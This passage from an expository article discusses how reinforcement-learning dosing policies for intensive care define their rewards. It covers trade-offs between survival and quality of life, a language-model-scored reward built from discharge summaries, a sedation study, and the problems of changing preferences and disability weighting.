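Neither A nor B beats C on both survival and quality-weighted survival, so a program that keeps the outcomes separate would offer all three. But no value of *w* gives C the highest reward. A patient could still reasonably prefer C, for example if she mainly wants to live at home and a quality of 0.6 is enough for that. This problem does not arise with only two treatments. Butler and colleagues proved that some weighted sum then reproduces the choices of any patient who always prefers a treatment that is better on both outcomes.

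A program can also report the weight at which the choice changes, such as 0.61 for A and B. *Optimizing DTRs via threshold utility analysis on quality adjusted survival* (2021) does this for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and shows how the best plan for a patient changes with the side effects or cost of the treatments. A family could use such a threshold without stating an exact weight, because they would only have to judge whether their own weight was above or below it.

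*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes* (2012) recommends a set of treatments when outcomes conflict. A related method in reinforcement learning keeps a single reward, such as survival, and offers every treatment whose value is close to the best. Templin and colleagues explain that doctors and patients can then choose among these treatments by side effects, invasiveness or cost. The method values each set by its worst treatment, so the estimate still holds if people choose that one.

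With a tolerance of 5%, if the best dose gives 84% survival, the set includes every dose that gives at least 79.8%, so a patient could choose one with 80% survival for other reasons. This suits fluid and vasopressor dosing, where the records rarely support finer distinctions. It does not help the patient choosing between A and B, because the cut-off would be 57% and B gives only 45%. Templin and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, arguing that the method never lets people give up a substantial part of the reward for something they value more. A tolerance of 25% would barely include B, but it would also include treatments that lower survival as much and offer nothing in return.

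### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues looked for a broader measure of success in the discharge summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They used 25,370 intensive-care stays of sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the patient's course:

- 1: a rapid death that different treatment might have prevented
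- 2: death after a long or largely irreversible decline
- 3: survival with severe unresolved complications, or close to the end of life
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with a good recovery

The model also estimated how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. The team then formed pairs of patients with different scores and trained a neural network to give the better course the higher total reward. The network assigns a reward to every four-hour step, based on the patient's measurements and the doses given. If *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are the totals for two stays, the model takes the probability that stay *i* went better to be

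P(*i* better than *j*) = e^*R*ᵢ / (e^*R*ᵢ + e^*R*ⱼ).

Pairs with a larger difference in scores and more informative summaries count for more in training.

The learned reward distinguished among survivors, which a mortality-only reward cannot do. Its correlation with a score for discharge destination, such as home or a nursing facility, was 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the mortality-only reward. The summaries given to the language model described the discharge, so some improvement was to be expected.

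The team compared policies by measuring how far each patient's doses were from the recommended ones, adjusting for age, SOFA score, other illnesses, lactate and a few other measurements at the start. Patients whose doses were closer to those of the new policy spent more of their first seven days alive and free of organ support, and their shock resolved sooner. Both associations were stronger than those for policies trained on other rewards. The association with hospital mortality was about the same as that for the mortality-only policy (coefficients of 0.48 and 0.50). The policies ranked in the same order among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, although the associations were weaker.

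These results share a weakness with the plots of mortality against the dose gap. The new policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, so a patient's distance from it partly reflects the dose they received. A day on a vasopressor cannot count as free of organ support, and shock has not resolved until the vasopressor stops. Patients who needed more of the drug would therefore be further from the policy and do worse on both measures, even if the policy's doses had no advantage. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start but not for how they deteriorated later. A policy of random doses showed only weak associations, but it is a poor check for this problem because it does not favour low doses, and a policy of never treating anyone would be a better one.

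Confounding by indication may also affect the reward, because the network takes doses as an input and could learn to penalise high doses regardless of their effect. In milder cases, the learned reward fell steadily as doses rose. This may reflect real harm from unnecessary treatment, but the same pattern would appear if doctors gave higher doses because they recognised danger that the measurements did not capture.

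#### Whose preferences the summaries express

Doctors write discharge summaries to describe an illness and its treatment, and may not mention what the patient thought of the result. The language model's instructions determine how it scores each description. Tan and colleagues told it to act as an expert intensive-care doctor and defined the five scores themselves. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries by the same rules, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the model applied the rules as doctors would, but not that patients would accept the rules.

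Some patients would rank these outcomes differently. The instructions strongly favour a score of 3, meaning a poor outcome, for a move to hospice or comfort care. A man with septic shock and advanced cancer who chose comfort care would probably score 3 if he left for a hospice and 2 if he died in hospital, however content he was with his decision. New and lasting dependence on dialysis also strongly favours a 3, whether the patient would gladly accept it or would rather have died. The reward reflects researchers' and doctors' views of a good result beyond survival, but it applies the same ranking to every patient.

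### A reward for pain relief without survival

Leaving survival out of the reward may be dangerous too. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) tested this in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, using 47,144 intensive-care stays of 30,087 adults from MIMIC-IV. Their system recommends hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative: propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. A recurrent neural network summarises the patient's earlier measurements and doses, and a training term keeps the recommendations close to the doses clinicians gave.

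The team trained two policies with the same method. For the first, the reward depended only on reported pain. For the second, it also included death up to 30 days after discharge:

total reward = −(average pain ÷ maximum pain) − 10 × (1 if the patient died, otherwise 0)

Without discounting, raising the risk of death by one percentage point lowers the expected total reward by 0.1, as much as one extra point of average pain on a ten-point scale does.

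They then measured how closely clinicians' doses had matched each policy in the 20% of stays held out for testing. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less reported pain. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was also associated with higher mortality (rank correlation 0.119), whereas closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). The difference appeared mainly in patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol, while the joint policy did the reverse.

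The joint policy's correlation with pain was also stronger, so the study found no sign of a conflict between relieving pain and preserving life. But the correlations do not show that either policy would change mortality. Clinicians' doses matched the joint policy less often in patients with many other illnesses, who are also more likely to die. This difference alone could make agreement with the joint policy look protective, and the team did not adjust the correlations for illness. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the findings preliminary and list confounding by indication as a limitation.

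The study is consistent with the argument for keeping survival in the reward, but it does not test a mortality-only reward. Testing one would require a third policy, trained on survival alone, to show how much pain patients might suffer when the reward does not include pain.

The weight of 10 did not come from patients either. The team tried several weights along with other settings and kept the combination whose networks best fitted held-back data. They wanted death to outweigh any possible improvement in pain, but their discount factor of 0.99 per hour shrinks a penalty at the end of the stay much more than pain along the way. Seen from the first hour of a five-day stay, a death counts about five times as much as constant maximum pain. For a 15-day stay the two count the same, and for longer stays pain counts more.

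### Missing outcomes and missing answers

A reward can include later quality of life only if someone has measured it, and intensive-care databases rarely contain such measurements. Tan and colleagues used discharge location as a substitute. Discharge location is available for almost every patient, but whether a patient goes home also depends on who lives there and what care the family can afford.

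Following survivors for months would give better data, though many drop out. Dropout is a bigger problem for a combined measure of time and quality than for survival alone. Suppose two patients leave a study after one year, one at a quality of 0.9 and the other at 0.3. Their records stop at 0.9 and 0.3 quality-adjusted years, so the stopping point depends on the patient's health, which biases the results of standard survival methods. Statisticians can correct for this if the records show why people drop out. Randomised trials with long follow-up would be the best source. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* (Bakoyannis, 2023) presents a method for trials that record patients' movements between states of health. The method can take account of preferences between length and quality of life.

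#### Patients who cannot be asked

The questionnaire methods only work for patients who can answer. People with back pain or kidney disease usually can, but many patients in septic shock are sedated or confused. Staff can ask relatives or look for an earlier statement of the patient's wishes, though a patient may have neither, and staff cannot delay the first doses.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the Patient Preference Predictor, a statistical alternative that Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and choices in imagined medical situations. A model would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an unconscious patient would most likely want. A dosing system could in principle take its *w* from such a model. It would then treat patients according to what similar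 people prefer, so it would serve patients worst when they disagreed with most people of their age and faith.

Some wishes do not correspond to any value of *w*. The 78-year-old woman in the earlier example wanted treatment until the weekend and no dialysis. A developer could remove dialysis from the treatments the program may recommend. Zitovsky and colleagues already let the list of permitted treatments depend on the patient's history. Staff could record a refusal in the same way, provided they could change the list as soon as the patient or family changed their minds.

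#### Preferences that change

Patients may change their priorities after they experience a treatment or its results. Kosorok and colleagues say this makes it harder to extend the questionnaire method beyond one decision. Zhong and colleagues address the problem by asking patients about their preferences again at each stage. *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes* (2016), a doctoral thesis, also accounts for how satisfied patients were with earlier results. Zitovsky and colleagues instead assume that each patient has one underlying preference, which successive answers reveal more clearly. They recommend asking about stable, long-term priorities because a patient's satisfaction with the latest treatment may not last.

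Each approach could fail in intensive care. A patient who is exhausted and in pain on day three may say she wants everything to stop, then feel differently a week later. Or she may say it because she has understood for the first time what the treatment involves, in which case her new answer is better than her earlier one. A doctor can talk to her to find out which it is, but a program that receives only her answer cannot tell the two cases apart.

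#### Quality weights and disability

Patients may also rate life with a disability more highly after living with it. If the patient in the opening example rates life after treatment A at 0.4 before treatment, her choice depends on *w*. If she would rate it at 0.6 a year later, A is better at every value of *w*. Her first rating may underestimate how well she would adapt, but she has to decide before she has that experience, and she may have good reasons for not wanting to become someone who has adapted.

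When the reward uses the general public's ratings of quality of life, a patient's existing disability can change which treatment the program recommends. Suppose a treatment gives two patients the same five-percentage-point increase in their chance of surviving and returning to their previous lives, and the reward deducts 0.04 for the discomfort it causes. For a patient whose usual quality of life is rated 1, the gain is 0.05, which exceeds the deduction, so the program recommends the treatment. For a wheelchair user whose quality of life the public rates at 0.7, the gain is only 0.035, so the program recommends against it.

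Developers can prevent this by measuring each patient's quality of life relative to what it was before the illness, so that both patients start at 1 and the reward counts only new losses. Deciding how much a new loss should count still requires a rating. For a choice like the one between A and B, the patient's own rating is the most justified one to use.
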